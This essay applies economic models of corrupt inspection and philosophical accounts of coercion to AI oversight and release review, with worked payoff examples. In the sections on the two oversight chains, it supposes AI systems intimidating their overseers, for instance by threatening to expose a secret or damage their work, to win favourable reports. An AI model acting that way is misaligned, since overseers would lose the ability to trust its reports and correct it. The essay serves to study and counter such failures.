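# Extortion and collusion in AI oversight: how to tell which form a failure takes and choose a remedy

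## The three parties and the two forms of corruption

In oversight, one party checks another's conduct and reports on it to a third. It often fails because the checker is careless or unskilled. It becomes corrupt when a payment, a favour or a threat shapes what the checker reports. Economists have studied corrupt inspection since the 1980s, mostly with tax collectors, police officers and regulators in mind, and their main tool is a model with three parties.

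The *principal* is the party that needs the information. The *supervisor* inspects on the principal's behalf and reports back. The *supervised party* does what the principal cares about but cannot observe directly. Economists usually call the supervised party the "agent", but in AI that word means a system that carries out tasks on its own.

Traffic policing is an everyday example. The public wants drivers to stay sober and stop at red lights, but nobody can watch every junction, so the public pays police officers to watch and punishes drivers based on what the officers report. The public is the principal, the officer is the supervisor and the driver is the supervised party. This arrangement is weakest at the roadside, where the officer and driver can make a deal before the officer reports anything.

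The model is usually traced to Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), though Vafai (2017) gives equal credit to earlier work by Antle (1984). In the 1985 working-paper version, Tirole lists nine such trios, including a manager, a foreman and a worker; a government, its defence department and a contractor; and a restaurant owner, a maître d' and a waiter.

Tirole argues that honest reporting would be easy to get if the principal could see every payment in the organisation. The principal would pay the supervisor a flat wage regardless of the report, and the supervisor would have no reason to lie. "Hidden transfers" between the supervisor and the supervised party, which the principal cannot observe or cannot prove, create such a reason. Suppose a production engineer samples the pieces that a worker has made and counts the faulty ones. If a high count costs them money, the two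 do better by agreeing on a low count and sharing the gain. In an extreme version, where the principal learns only that the pieces arrived, the engineer's report is worthless and the principal might as well not hire an engineer.

An arrangement of this sort about a report, hidden from the principal, is a *side deal*. Treating the transfers as money simplifies the mathematics, but Tirole expected most hidden transfers to take other forms. The sociologist Michel Crozier provided some evidence for this. He studied a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly, and found that foremen usually sided with their employees and told management little about what went on in their shops.

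### Collusion, extortion and framing

*Controlling Collusion and Extortion*, by Mishra and Mookherjee, defines *collusion* as inspectors under-reporting offences in exchange for bribes, and *extortion* as inspectors extracting bribes by threatening to over-report. A drunk driver who pays an officer to ignore the breath test result is colluding with the officer. A sober driver who pays because the officer will otherwise swear that the car ran a red light is a victim of extortion. The paper's historical example is tax farming, in which medieval rulers let private collectors keep what they collected. The collectors had no reason to under-report anyone's income, but they had a strong reason to threaten citizens with false charges of evasion.

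Collusion benefits both the supervisor and the supervised party and harms the principal, whereas in extortion the supervisor's gain is the supervised party's loss, as with the officer and the driver. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2008) base their whole analysis in *Bribery vs. extortion* on this contrast, but they use "bribery" for what Mishra and Mookherjee call "collusion". That can mislead, because most people would also call the sober driver's payment a bribe. It is clearer to use *bribery* for any payment or favour meant to influence a report, whether freely offered or extracted, and *collusion* for the side deal from which both parties gain.

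A supervisor can collude without falsifying a finding by agreeing not to look, as when an officer takes a bribe not to set up a checkpoint. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes a deal to misrepresent what an inspection found from a deal, made beforehand, in which the supervisor takes a payment and stops monitoring.

*Framing* is a false or incomplete report that makes a well-behaved party look bad. For Khalil and colleagues, it happens when extortion fails. The driver refuses to pay and the officer files the false charge anyway, so there is no side deal between them. Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, treat the threat to frame an innocent person and the actual framing as separate acts with separate penalties.

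A principal who checks inspectors' reports against the facts may miss successful extortion, because the report can be true. Collusion over a finding and framing both leave a false report, but when the sober driver pays to avoid a false charge, the officer correctly records no offence.

How much can an inspector extract this way? Mishra and Mookherjee work it out for a factory that faces a fine for pollution. Call the correct fine *f* and the inflated fine that the inspector threatens *F*. The factory can appeal at a cost *L*. With probability *x* the court discovers the truth, in which case the factory pays only *f* and gets its costs back. Otherwise it pays *F* and has lost *L* as well. Appealing therefore costs, on average, *xf* + (1 − *x*)(*F* + *L*), and the factory will put up with the inflated fine as long as *F* is no larger than that. The inspector, who faces a penalty if an appeal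 succeeds, pushes *F* exactly to the point where the factory stops caring which it does:

*F* = *f* + *L*(1 − *x*)/*x*

If an appeal costs 100 and the court finds the truth half the time, the inspector can threaten a fine 100 above the correct one. If the court finds the truth one time in five, the margin rises to 400, or to whatever the factory has left to lose if that is less. So the strength of the threat depends a good deal on whether the victim has another way to establish the facts.

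Extortion and collusion can also occur in the same deal. Mishra and Mookherjee find that when inspectors earn ordinary civil-service pay, the inspector and the factory usually agree to under-report. The inspector never carries out the threat to over-report, but the threat raises the bribe the factory pays. A side deal whose terms depend on one party's threat to hurt the other is called *extortionary collusion*, and the report it produces looks like any other under-report.

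### Hard and soft evidence

The type of evidence determines which of these abuses a supervisor can commit. A supervisor can hide *hard* evidence but cannot forge it. Khalil and colleagues give the example of a blood sample, where an officer can ignore a tainted sample but cannot create one. A supervisor can make *soft* evidence support any claim. An officer's word that a car ran a red light is soft evidence, and a red-light camera makes the evidence harder.

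Most of the early models had little to do with extortion because they assumed hard evidence. The standard version allows only collusion, since the supervisor can conceal evidence that would hurt the supervised party but cannot fabricate any against it, as Burguet, Ganuza and Montalvo (2016) point out in *The microeconomics of corruption*, a survey of thirty years of this research.

Khalil and colleagues explain why a supervisor with hard evidence, which can be hidden but not forged, usually cannot extort by threatening to hide good news. Suppose a supervisor checks whether an employee has worked, and may find proof of work, proof of shirking, or nothing conclusive. If the evidence is hard, the worst the supervisor can do to a diligent employee is hide the proof of work and report that the check was inconclusive. The supervisor would gain from this only if the principal paid for inconclusive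 reports. The principal has no reason to, because a supervisor who has found nothing and cannot forge evidence has no other report to make, and so needs no payment to report honestly. The employee can ignore the threat because the supervisor would gain nothing by carrying it out.

The analysis changes when forging evidence takes two people. An officer alone cannot produce a clean blood sample for a drunk driver, but can easily swap one in with the driver's help. The evidence is then hard for the supervisor alone but soft for the pair. In the workplace version, a supervisor who has found nothing conclusive can fabricate proof of work with the employee and split the employee's bonus. To prevent this, the principal must reward the supervisor for honestly reporting "inconclusive". But a supervisor who had proof of good work and buried it would collect the same reward. This makes the threat to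 bury proof credible, so the payment meant to stop collusion makes extortion possible. Khalil and colleagues conclude that a principal should sometimes tolerate collusion but never extortion, because of how each affects the incentive to behave well.

A supervisor can therefore frame someone either by inventing an offence, as Mishra and Mookherjee's inspector does, or by leaving out a good result, as the supervisor does in Khalil and colleagues' model. The omission is much harder to catch because every statement in the report may be accurate.

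### Where the law draws the line

Lawyers have drawn the same distinction for centuries, but the line is still unclear. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime warns in its teaching module *Bribery versus Extortion* (2018) that the line varies between jurisdictions and that one person can often be guilty of both. Its rough rule is that people pay a bribe to get better than fair treatment, and pay an extortionist to avoid worse than fair treatment. Both sides are guilty in bribery, but in extortion by threat the payer is a victim. Applying the rule requires knowing what fair treatment would have been, which is the hard part of telling a threat from an offer. The distinction also blurs in practice. A survey in Nigeria found that officials solicited most bribes, in return for services they already had a duty to deliver.

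American federal law shows how far extortion and bribery can overlap. The main statute is the Hobbs Act of 1946. It covers two forms of extortion, one akin to robbery and the other akin to bribery, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Robbery, Extortion, and Bribery in One Place* (2018). The robbery-like form requires force, violence or fear. In the bribery-like form, called extortion "under colour of official right", a public official takes a payment that is not due, knowing that the payer expects an official act in return. For this second form, prosecutors do not have to prove duress or show that the official asked for the payment.

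The U.S. Supreme Court settled that last point in *Evans v. United States* (1992). An undercover FBI agent, posing as a property developer, had approached a county commissioner in Georgia named Evans for help in rezoning 25 acres. The agent started nearly all of their conversations and eventually gave Evans $7,000 in cash, which Evans did not declare. The Court upheld the conviction even though the jury did not have to find that Evans had asked for the money. The majority reasoned that extortion by an official at common law was roughly what people now call taking a bribe, and had never required a demand. Two federal appeals courts had ruled that the official must do something to bring about the payment, though they accepted that an unspoken custom or expectation could be enough. According to an article in the George Washington Law Review, Justice Thomas argued in dissent that the ruling erased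 an old and sensible distinction between a deal with two guilty parties and a crime with a victim.

The case drew on a scholarly argument over whether it matters who proposes the payment. The majority relied heavily on the legal historian James Lindgren, whose research showed that the old offence needed no demand and that bribery and official extortion overlapped. In a later article, Lindgren argued that one principle underlies bribery, official extortion and blackmail, which is part of the reason people find them hard to separate. Khalil and colleagues report an argument by Ian Ayres, another law professor, that where corruption is endemic, a person who offers money first may well be a victim of extortion, because they already know what happens to people who do not pay.

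*Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) examines Ayres's claim that a judge who sells lenient verdicts also has a motive to punish too harshly the defendants who pay nothing, since a reputation for harshness raises what the next defendant will pay. Ayres wanted new trials for those convicted without having paid. Judge Richard Posner, among others, doubted that such a judge would bother to over-punish anyone. The paper's model supports Ayres, even for a judge with few cases left to hear. A defendant who bribes such a judge is paying out of fear, though perhaps no one has made a threat.

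Lindgren and Ayres do not really disagree, since both give reasons to distrust "who spoke first?" as a test. Khalil and colleagues replace it with the question of whether the misreport helps or hurts the supervised party. That question is also better for AI oversight, because the parties may reach an understanding without anyone proposing it.

### Two chains in an AI release

None of these economists was writing about AI, so applying their model to it is an inference, though a fairly small one, because the people responsible for an AI system also depend on reports about conduct they cannot fully watch. Releasing a system complicates the comparison because it involves two inspections, one on top of the other.

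In the first inspection, a company's *overseers*, who may be staff or monitoring software, watch what its AI system does and report to the company. In the second, *reviewers* inside or outside the company judge the company itself by assessing whether its system is fit for release, and they report to the board, a regulator or the public.

| | Traffic policing | Overseer chain | Reviewer chain |
|---|---|---|---|
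| Principal | The public | The developer | The board, a regulator or the public |
| Supervisor | Police officer | Overseers of the AI system | Reviewers of the release |
| Supervised party | Driver | The AI system | The developer |
| Subject of the report | Did the driver break the law? | Does the system behave as intended? | Is the system fit for release? |

The developer is the principal in one chain and the supervised party in the other. (Where the principal is the company's own board, "the developer" means the managers and teams who want to ship the product.) The same evidence goes up both chains, so a single omission can affect the developer in two ways. Suppose an overseer leaves a worrying test result out of a report. This harms the developer in the overseer chain, because it has paid for information about its system and not received it. At the same time, the omission may help the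 developer in the reviewer chain, because approval is easier to get when the file doesn't contain the worrying result.

Payments will seldom be in cash. Khalil and colleagues note that both bribes and extortion payments can be favours between members of an organisation, and that a supervisor's official reward can be promotion or a good reputation. A reviewer might hope for future contracts. It is less obvious what an AI system could offer an overseer or take from one, but the model applies to any transfer that one side values and the principal does not see.

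The two forms of corruption correspond only partly to the two chains. AI systems that coax or pressure their overseers can be seen as the extortion problem, since pressure on an overseer involves one party getting its way at the other's expense. Developers and reviewers who overlook faults together can be seen as the collusion problem, since both can gain from a favourable report.

The first difficulty is the direction of the threat. In the standard model, the inspector makes the threat. The officer can extort from the driver by threatening to write a bad report. The textbook case in an AI release would be a reviewer who lets a developer know that the safety assessment will turn out badly unless the developer hires the reviewer's consultancy. An AI system that pressures its overseers for a good report is instead the party being inspected. Because it does not write the report, it must threaten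 some other harm, such as exposing a secret or damaging work that the overseer depends on.

*Intimidation* is a threat by the supervised party against the supervisor, made to get a favourable report. The nearest legal parallel is *Sekhar v. United States*. According to Quimbee's case brief, the general counsel to a public comptroller recommended against investing in a fund, and anonymous emails then threatened to reveal the counsel's alleged extramarital affair unless the recommendation changed. Investigators traced the emails to the computer of Giridhar Sekhar, a managing partner of the firm that ran the fund, and a jury convicted Sekhar of attempted extortion. An AI system that threatens its overseer is likewise threatening its assessor to get a better assessment.

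In 2013 the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Sekhar v. United States*. It held that extortion under the Hobbs Act means obtaining property that can pass from one person to another, and that a lawyer's recommendation is not such property. Sekhar's conduct was coercion, an offence that Congress had left out when it borrowed the definition of extortion from New York law. Courthouse News quotes Justice Scalia as saying that extortion "did not cover mere coercion to act, or to refrain from acting." The ruling concerns one federal statute, and the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Investment recommendation is not "obtainable property" for purposes of Hobbs Act prosecution* (2013) observes that Wisconsin's comparable law lets prosecutors charge such conduct as extortion or as coercion. Still, the Court's reasoning identifies a real difference between the officer at the roadside,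 who wants something the driver has, and Sekhar, who wanted the counsel to reach a different conclusion.

Economists have also modelled threats in this direction, outside the standard inspection model. In one application of their model, Dal Bó and colleagues study a lobby that wants permits from a series of officials and can offer each one money, threaten harm, or do both. The harm might be a smear campaign, legal harassment or violence. An official who expects certain punishment for refusing will accept a bribe that is smaller by exactly the harm the punishment would do. In their worked example, an official needs 3 to make up for the guilt and risk of taking the bribe, and punishment would do 1.3 of harm, so a lobby with a fearsome enough reputation needs to pay only 1.7. A lobby can thus combine intimidation and bribery against the same official, and an outsider who noticed only the payment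 would call it simple collusion.

The same confusion can arise with an AI system. An overseer who gives in to a threat and one who has taken a favour both file a clean report on a system that has not earned it. Readers can't tell from the report which happened, but the two overseers need different treatment, and the standard safeguard against extortion helps neither. In Mishra and Mookherjee's model, that safeguard is the factory's right of appeal, which protects the supervised party from a supervisor who lies about it, whereas an overseer threatened by an AI system needs protection from the supervised party.

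## How to tell a threat from an offer

A report does not show whether its author gave in to a threat or took a favour. To find out, an investigator has to work out the author's *no-deal baseline*, which is what they would have received if nobody had approached them. A threat leaves a person below this baseline if they refuse, whereas an offer leaves them at the baseline if they refuse and above it if they comply.

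Four questions about the person who received the approach will classify most cases:

1. What would they have received with no approach?
2. What does refusing now bring them?
3. What does complying bring them?
4. Would they rather the approach had never happened?

That person is usually the supervisor, but the same questions work for a developer whom a reviewer has approached.

### A worked example

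Suppose a reviewer expects to earn 100 from a developer this year. The developer owes 60 for the review of a new system, whatever the verdict, and the other 40 comes from a contract that the developer renews every year. The reviewer's evidence suggests that the system is not ready.

If a reviewer expects to earn 100, a developer who promises to raise the total to 130 in return for approval is making an offer, provided the reviewer would still get 100 after refusing. The developer is making a threat if refusing would end the contract and leave the reviewer with 60, while approving would bring only the original 100. A reviewer who gives in to the threat earns exactly what they expected, so an auditor looking for unusual payments would find none.

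Now suppose the developer has never renewed a reviewer's contract, and this reviewer did not expect renewal. The no-deal baseline is then 60. If the developer promises renewal in return for approval, it is now making an offer, although the words and the sums are the same as before.

| Developer's proposal | No approach | Refuse | Approve | Extra from approving | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
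| Bonus for approval | 100 | 100 | 130 | 30 | Offer |
| Expected renewal only for approval | 100 | 60 | 100 | 40 | Threat |
| Unexpected renewal only for approval | 60 | 60 | 100 | 40 | Offer |
| Bonus for approval, no renewal after refusal | 100 | 60 | 130 | 70 | Both |

The reviewer gets 40 more for approving than for refusing, whether or not they expected the renewal. A principal who only wants to know how strong the incentive to approve was can therefore ignore the baseline and subtract one payoff from the other. The principal needs the baseline to decide who wronged whom and what to do about it.

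Renewal is rarely certain or ruled out before the proposal is made. If it had an even chance, the baseline is 80, so the reviewer ends up 20 worse off by refusing and 20 better off by approving. For any chance of renewal *p*, the proposal contains a threat worth 40*p* and an offer worth 40(1 − *p*), which always add up to 40. People who argue over whether a developer bullied a reviewer or tempted them may really be disagreeing about *p*. Past renewals and budget plans are better evidence of *p* than the wording of an email.

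### Nozick and the normal course of events

Most philosophical work on this distinction goes back to Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969). According to the summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, one person coerces another when they credibly announce a consequence that would make some action less attractive, and the other person gives up the action partly to avoid that consequence.

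On this account, a reviewer who defies a threat has faced attempted coercion but has not been coerced. Some philosophers reject the condition that the threat must succeed, since whether it does may depend only on the target's mood that day. Their view is more useful for oversight, because a developer whose threat fails against a stubborn reviewer may well threaten the next one.

A proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than the baseline, meaning what would normally happen without the proposal. Otherwise it is an offer. The wording alone doesn't settle which it is, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a robber and a drug company could both propose "your money or your life". The robber is making a threat, since a passer-by who keeps their money gets hurt, and people who keep their money don't normally get hurt. A travel agent is making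 an offer, since a customer who turns it down gets no holiday but had none before.

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", but "expected" can mean what people predict or what they have a right to expect. In his best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is the beating the slave predicts, but a threat if the baseline is what morality requires, which is no beatings at all.

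When the usual course of events differs from the morally required one, Nozick used whichever the recipient prefers as the baseline. The slave would prefer the course without beatings, so the proposal is a threat. In another of Nozick's cases, a dealer who normally sells an addict drugs for $20 will now supply them only if the addict beats somebody up. Morally the dealer should supply nothing, but the addict prefers the usual sale, so this too is a threat.

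Preferences should count only when the baselines diverge. The philosopher Michael Gorr saw no good reason for this limit and proposed letting preferences decide every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that most people would prefer free electricity, so on Gorr's view a power company that cuts off customers for not paying would be coercing them. Reviewers would likewise prefer to have every contract renewed automatically, but that preference cannot be enough to turn an ordinary negotiation into a threat.

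The recipient's alternatives create another difficulty. Harry Frankfurt objected that if the baseline is what the other party usually does, a shopkeeper who raises a price is threatening the customers. Zimmerman (1981) replies in *Coercive Wage Offers* that the baseline should include what people could do for themselves. A customer who can buy more cheaply next door has received only an unattractive offer. Similarly, a reviewer who can replace the lost contract with equally good work elsewhere still earns 100 after refusing, so the developer's threat is empty. A reviewer with a single large client is much more vulnerable to the threat.

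### Wertheimer and what people are owed

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) uses a moral baseline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wertheimer counts a proposal as a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than they *ought* to be, which often means that it would violate their rights. On this account, the threat coerces only if the recipient has no reasonable choice except to give in. Someone threatened with a beating might have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but if the demand were to commit a murder, refusing might still be reasonable.

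The two baselines are easy to confuse. *Payment in challenge studies*, an article on paying volunteers in medical research, applies Wertheimer's test to argue that payment is not coercive, since volunteers can still decline. But it states the first part of the test as leaving a person worse off than they would *otherwise* be, which omits the moral element. The two versions probably give the same answer about payment, but they may give different answers about the reviewer's contract, because a developer rarely owes anyone a renewal. Under the moral version, withholding the contract is not a threat if the only right in question is a right to the contract, but it is a threat if reviewers also have a right not to lose work over an honest verdict.

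Zimmerman makes a similar complaint about moral baselines when discussing whether employers coerce workers by offering them a choice between a bad job and starvation. People on both sides of that debate treat coercion as a reason to condemn the arrangement. But with a moral baseline, they have to decide whether the arrangement is just before they can call it coercive, so the charge of coercion adds nothing. Zimmerman also thinks that coercion is bad because it undermines freedom, and that a moral baseline gives a different, wrong explanation.

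Several examples support a non-moral test. In one, which Zimmerman takes from Daniel Lyons, a donor will stop giving money to a college unless it admits more women. The donor owes the college nothing and is asking for something just, yet this is plainly a threat. Stevens (1988) observes in *Coercive Offers* that people also call blackmail a threat, whether the secret is an affair, which the blackmailer should keep quiet, or a crime, which he should report. By the same reasoning, an AI system would be making a threat if it said it would expose its overseer's real misconduct unless the overseer did what it wanted.

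A drawback of a non-moral test is that many of the threats it identifies are legitimate. Stevens gives the example of an employer who tells an embezzler to stop or be fired. A board that tells its reviewers to do careful work or lose the contract is also threatening them, and it should be free to do so. The threat becomes corrupt when the penalty depends on the report's conclusion, regardless of the evidence.

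Wertheimer's position was more flexible than the two-part test suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* says that he accepted several baselines and thought the choice among them depended on what was at issue. That seems right for oversight. An investigator trying to learn why a report was false should start from what the reviewer could realistically have expected. Someone deciding how far to excuse the reviewer also needs to ask what the reviewer was entitled to and whether they had a reasonable alternative.

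### Baselines that someone has pushed down

A realistic prediction of someone's prospects can mislead if the party approaching them has already made those prospects worse. For example, a developer might cancel a reviewer's contract renewal in January, then offer to restore it in March in return for approval. This is an offer if the baseline is the reviewer's prospects in March, after the developer has cancelled the renewal.

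In such cases, Zimmerman asks whether the proposer blocked a better alternative. In one example, a factory owner kidnaps a worker and abandons them on an island. The next day the kidnapper offers the worker a miserable job, and the only alternative is starvation. A second factory owner on the island, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, makes the same offer. Both exploit the worker, but Zimmerman thinks only the kidnapper's offer is coercive.

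Other philosophers hold that only threats can coerce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this dispute may be mostly about words, since the coercion in such cases seems to lie in whatever the proposer did to trap the recipient. Either way, an investigator should measure from before the interference, which in the example means before January, when the reviewer still expected 100.

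Motive complicates the distinction between a threat and an offer. Zimmerman compares two prosecutors who bring a serious charge and later offer to reduce it in exchange for a guilty plea. One believed in the charge and thought of the bargain afterwards. The other had a weak case and brought the charge to frighten the defendant into a deal. Zimmerman tentatively thinks only the second prosecutor acts coercively. Similarly, if a developer ended the reviewer's contract to save money and found the money again in March, its offer to restore the contract is an ordinary one, though it is corrupt if the developer asks for approval in return.

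Debts raise the same problem. Suppose a lender has given up on a long-overdue debt, and the debtor then agrees to repay it if the lender does an unpleasant task. Compared with what the lender now expects, this is an offer. Zimmerman calls it a coercive offer because the debtor is the reason the lender doesn't have the money. Stevens says of a similar case that the debtor is simply threatening not to pay. Both would object to a developer that is months late in paying a reviewer's fee and promises to pay once the reviewer gives approval.

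#### Harassment bribes

When officials routinely withhold what they owe, people end up paying what the economist Kaushik Basu calls *harassment bribes*, which are bribes to get something they are legally entitled to. *Why, for a Class of Bribes, the Act of Giving a Bribe...* (Basu, 2011) gives several examples from India. In one, a tax officer holds back a refund until the taxpayer hands over cash. In another, an exporter who has completed every formality still has to pay to get goods through customs.

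A customs officer who demands payment to clear goods is making a threat, even where such demands are routine. The exporter is already due clearance, so the baseline should be clearance without payment. If the baseline were instead what the exporter predicts, that the goods will stay in port unless somebody pays, the officer would appear to be selling a service. In *Legalizing Bribes*, Spagnolo and Dufwenberg describe harassment bribes as payments people make to avoid being denied what they are due. The UNODC's rule about better or worse than fair treatment gives the same answer, since fair treatment is a moral baseline.

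Basu contrasts these payments with bribes for large government contracts, where the payer has probably obtained something undeserved. He would spare only the harassed payer from punishment. The economist Jean Drèze complained in a newspaper column, *The bribing game* (2011), that Basu's proposal leaves out how the legal system is supposed to tell the two apart.

That complaint applies especially to the review of AI systems. *Legalization of Bribe Giving when Bribe Type Is Endogenous* defines a harassment bribe as one that an applicant pays to get approval for a project that already meets the legal requirements. By that definition, a developer with a sound system who pays a reviewer to stop delaying approval is a victim of extortion, while a developer who pays the same reviewer the same sum to overlook a system's faults is colluding. To tell which happened, an investigator has to know whether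 the system was sound, which is what the reviewer was supposed to find out.

### A bribe with a threat behind it

Many approaches combine a reward with a threat, and the payment can be misleading about who gained. In the lobbying example of Dal Bó and colleagues, an official who takes a bribe suffers a loss of 3 from guilt and risk. With no threat, the lobby pays a bribe of 3, which leaves the official no worse off than before. When the lobby threatens harm of 1.3, it can cut the bribe to 1.7. The official is then 1.3 worse off than if the lobby had never approached, whether they accept or refuse.

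The same formula covers demands for money. The lobby pays the official 3 minus the harm it can credibly threaten. If the harm is 5, the payment is −2, so the official grants the favour and also pays the lobby 2. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that, at least formally, interest groups and mafias may differ only in degree.

The fourth question, whether the person would rather never have been approached, helps here. Someone who can refuse an offer without being harmed is no worse off for having received it, apart from the nuisance. So if an official or a reviewer sincerely wishes that nobody had approached them, refusing would probably harm them in some way the investigator has missed.

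The reverse doesn't hold. In the last row of the table above, the reviewer gets 130 for approving and 60 for refusing, against a baseline of 100. A reviewer who puts the guilt and risk of a false approval at 10 ends up with 120 and is glad the developer approached them. A reviewer who faces the same threat but puts them at 50 ends up with 80, which still beats 60, so they approve and wish they had never heard from the developer.

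Philosophers call these mixtures "throffers". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts them as threats, since refusing leaves the recipient worse off than normal. In oversight, a side deal that results from a throffer is extortionary collusion. Both parties to any successful threat, even a robbery, prefer the deal to a refusal, so that preference doesn't show that both gained. Whether they did depends on how the deal compares with the no-deal baseline.

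Steiner's earlier scheme compared the values of complying, refusing, and receiving no proposal. Stevens shows that these three values are not enough, using the example of someone who says "take my beans for your cow, or I'll kill you." The owner prefers the trade to death but would rather keep the cow, so Steiner's scheme would classify this as a pure threat, although it includes a payment in beans. Stevens instead compares each choice, complying or refusing, with the same choice in a world without the proposal.

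When the two verdicts already have different consequences for the reviewer, a threat has to be judged against what each verdict would have brought without the developer's approach. Suppose approving brings the reviewer 100, while refusing brings only 80 because a failing verdict always means extra unpaid paperwork. A developer who reminds the reviewer of that paperwork has made no threat, because both payoffs stay the same. It would be a threat if the developer added pointless paperwork that reduced the payoff for refusing to 60.

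### Four cases that are neither

A report can favour the supervised party although nobody has threatened or paid the supervisor.

**Honest persuasion** changes the supervisor's view of the evidence without changing their rewards. For example, a developer might show the reviewer a test result they had overlooked. Even a good deal of pestering isn't a threat, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy excludes wheedling, disapproval and emotional manipulation from its account of coercion. But "emotional blackmail" is a threat because it attaches a harm to the other person's choice, as when someone says they will hurt themselves unless they get their way. The same would apply to an AI system that tried it on an overseer.

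**Deception** gives the supervisor false evidence. A developer who hands over doctored test results corrupts the report, but the reviewer has made no deal and may not know that anything is wrong. Not every lie belongs in this category, though. A bluff about what will happen to the reviewer is still a threat if the reviewer believes it.

**Honest error** can occur without anyone threatening the reviewer or making an offer. The reviewer runs the wrong test, or misreads the right one, and would have reported the same thing whatever the developer wanted. It can be hard to distinguish from an agreement not to look, since in both cases a problem can go unreported. Evidence that the reviewer's pay or prospects depended on the verdict makes honest error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

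A shared interest can bias a reviewer as strongly as a bribe. Suppose a reviewer owns shares that will rise if the system goes on sale. The reviewer and the developer both gain from approval, perhaps at the public's expense, but neither has given the other anything for it. American federal law draws a similar line. The bribery statute covers officials who take something of value "in return for being influenced in the performance of any official act", as quoted in a University of Virginia School of Law article on the legal scholar Deborah Hellman.

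The contract example is close to this boundary. If a developer quietly renews the contracts of lenient reviewers and drops strict reviewers, reviewers will soon understand that leniency is rewarded. This is an exchange even though nobody has proposed it. It differs from the shares because the developer controls the reward and makes it depend on the verdict.

| Question | Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
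| Did one party make a reward or penalty for the other depend on the report? | No | Neither form; consider persuasion, deception, error or a shared interest |
| Had that party already withheld something due, or blocked a better alternative to gain leverage? | Yes | Measure the baseline as if it had not |
| How do refusing and complying compare with the no-deal baseline? | Refusing is no worse, complying is better | Offer; collusion if both go through with it |
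| | Refusing is worse, complying brings no reward | Threat; extortion if it comes from the supervisor, intimidation if it comes from the supervised party |
| | Refusing is worse, complying brings a reward | Both; extortionary collusion if it leads to a side deal |
| Would the recipient rather the approach had never happened? | Yes, although refusing seems to cost nothing | Look for a hidden threat |

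## What each form does to the incentive to behave well

Whether a false report came from a threat or an offer affects who is to blame. The principal also needs to know how each one affects conduct, since inspection is largely meant to make good behaviour worthwhile. Economists measure this effect by *deterrence*, the amount a party can expect to pay for breaking a rule minus the amount it can expect to pay for keeping it. A party will break the rule if it would gain more than this difference by doing so.

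Suppose the fine for dumping waste is 10,000 and inspectors visit half of all factories. If the inspectors are honest, a factory that dumps pays 5,000 on average and a clean factory pays nothing, so deterrence, the difference between the two, is 5,000. If the inspectors take bribes of 5,000 from the factories they catch, dumping costs 2,500 on average. If they also demand 4,000 from every clean factory they visit, by threatening to report dumping that never happened, staying clean costs 2,000 on average and deterrence drops to 500.

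| Inspectors | Average cost of dumping | Average cost of staying clean | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Collude | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Extort | 5,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Do both | 2,500 | 2,000 | 500 |

Collusion reduces the penalty for breaking a rule, while extortion imposes a loss even on those who follow it. A factory that could gain 1,000 by dumping would not dump if its inspectors only colluded or only extorted, but it would if they did both.

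A factory that can reliably intimidate inspectors into filing a clean report faces no deterrence, because it pays neither a fine nor a bribe. Under collusion, having to pay the bribe still provides some deterrence.

Polinsky and Shavell give a general formula for deterrence when officers both take bribes and extort:

deterrence = (1 − *θ*) × *p* × *λ* × *f*

Here *f* is the fine, *p* is the chance of catching an offender, and *λ* is the share of the fine that an officer can extract. *θ* is the rate at which innocent people are exposed to a false charge, divided by the rate at which officers catch offenders. In their example, the fine is 10,000, officers catch 11% of offenders and can extract 70% of the fine, and *θ* is 0.3. Deterrence would be 1,100 without corruption. Bribery lowers it to 770, and extortion to 539. If innocent people were exposed to a false charge as often as offenders were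 caught, *θ* would be 1 and there would be no deterrence, however large the fine.

### Rewards for reporting violations

One way to fight collusion is to pay inspectors for the violations they report. Suppose the reward is 6,000. An inspector who keeps quiet about dumping gives up that reward, so the inspector will not accept a bribe below 6,000, and the factory will not pay more than the 10,000 fine. If they split the 4,000 difference evenly, the bribe is 8,000. They still collude, but dumping now costs the factory 4,000 on average, up from 2,500.

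The reward can help or do great damage, depending on whether inspectors can forge evidence. Before the reward, an inspector gained nothing by filing a false charge, so a clean factory might have refused to pay and expected the inspector to give up. Now a false charge earns the inspector 6,000, so the threat is credible and the inspector can demand anything between 6,000 and 10,000. If they again split the difference, a clean factory pays 8,000, the same as a guilty one, and deterrence is zero. If inspectors cannot forge evidence, clean factories pay nothing and deterrence is 4,000.

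Raising the reward to 10,000 would end collusion, because no factory would pay a bribe that large to avoid a fine of the same size. It would also end extortion, but only because the inspector would gain at least as much by filing the false charge as by taking money to withhold it.

Polinsky and Shavell add the possibility that the state catches corrupt officers. Suppose it uncovers 6% of false charges and fines the officer 10,000 for each. Framing is then profitable only if the reward is above 638. If the state also catches 10% of bribes and fines both sides 10,000, stopping bribery takes a reward of 8,000. Any reward between 638 and 8,000 leaves both forms of corruption profitable. In their model, the best reward is always at one end of this range, either low enough to remove the motive for framing or high enough to remove the motive for bribery.

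With Polinsky and Shavell's original figures, the low reward is best. Officers still take bribes, averaging about 7,500, but they no longer threaten innocent people, and deterrence recovers from 539 to 935. When Polinsky and Shavell assume instead that innocent people are harder to frame and that officers are weaker bargainers, the best reward rises to 9,600. Bribery stops, and the few innocent people whom officers can threaten pay almost 9,400 each.

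The same conflict affects rewards for people outside the chain of inspection, because a bounty for tips encourages false ones as well as true ones. Even so, *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) concludes that the benefits of paying whistleblowers seem to outweigh the drawbacks.

### When allowing some collusion is cheaper

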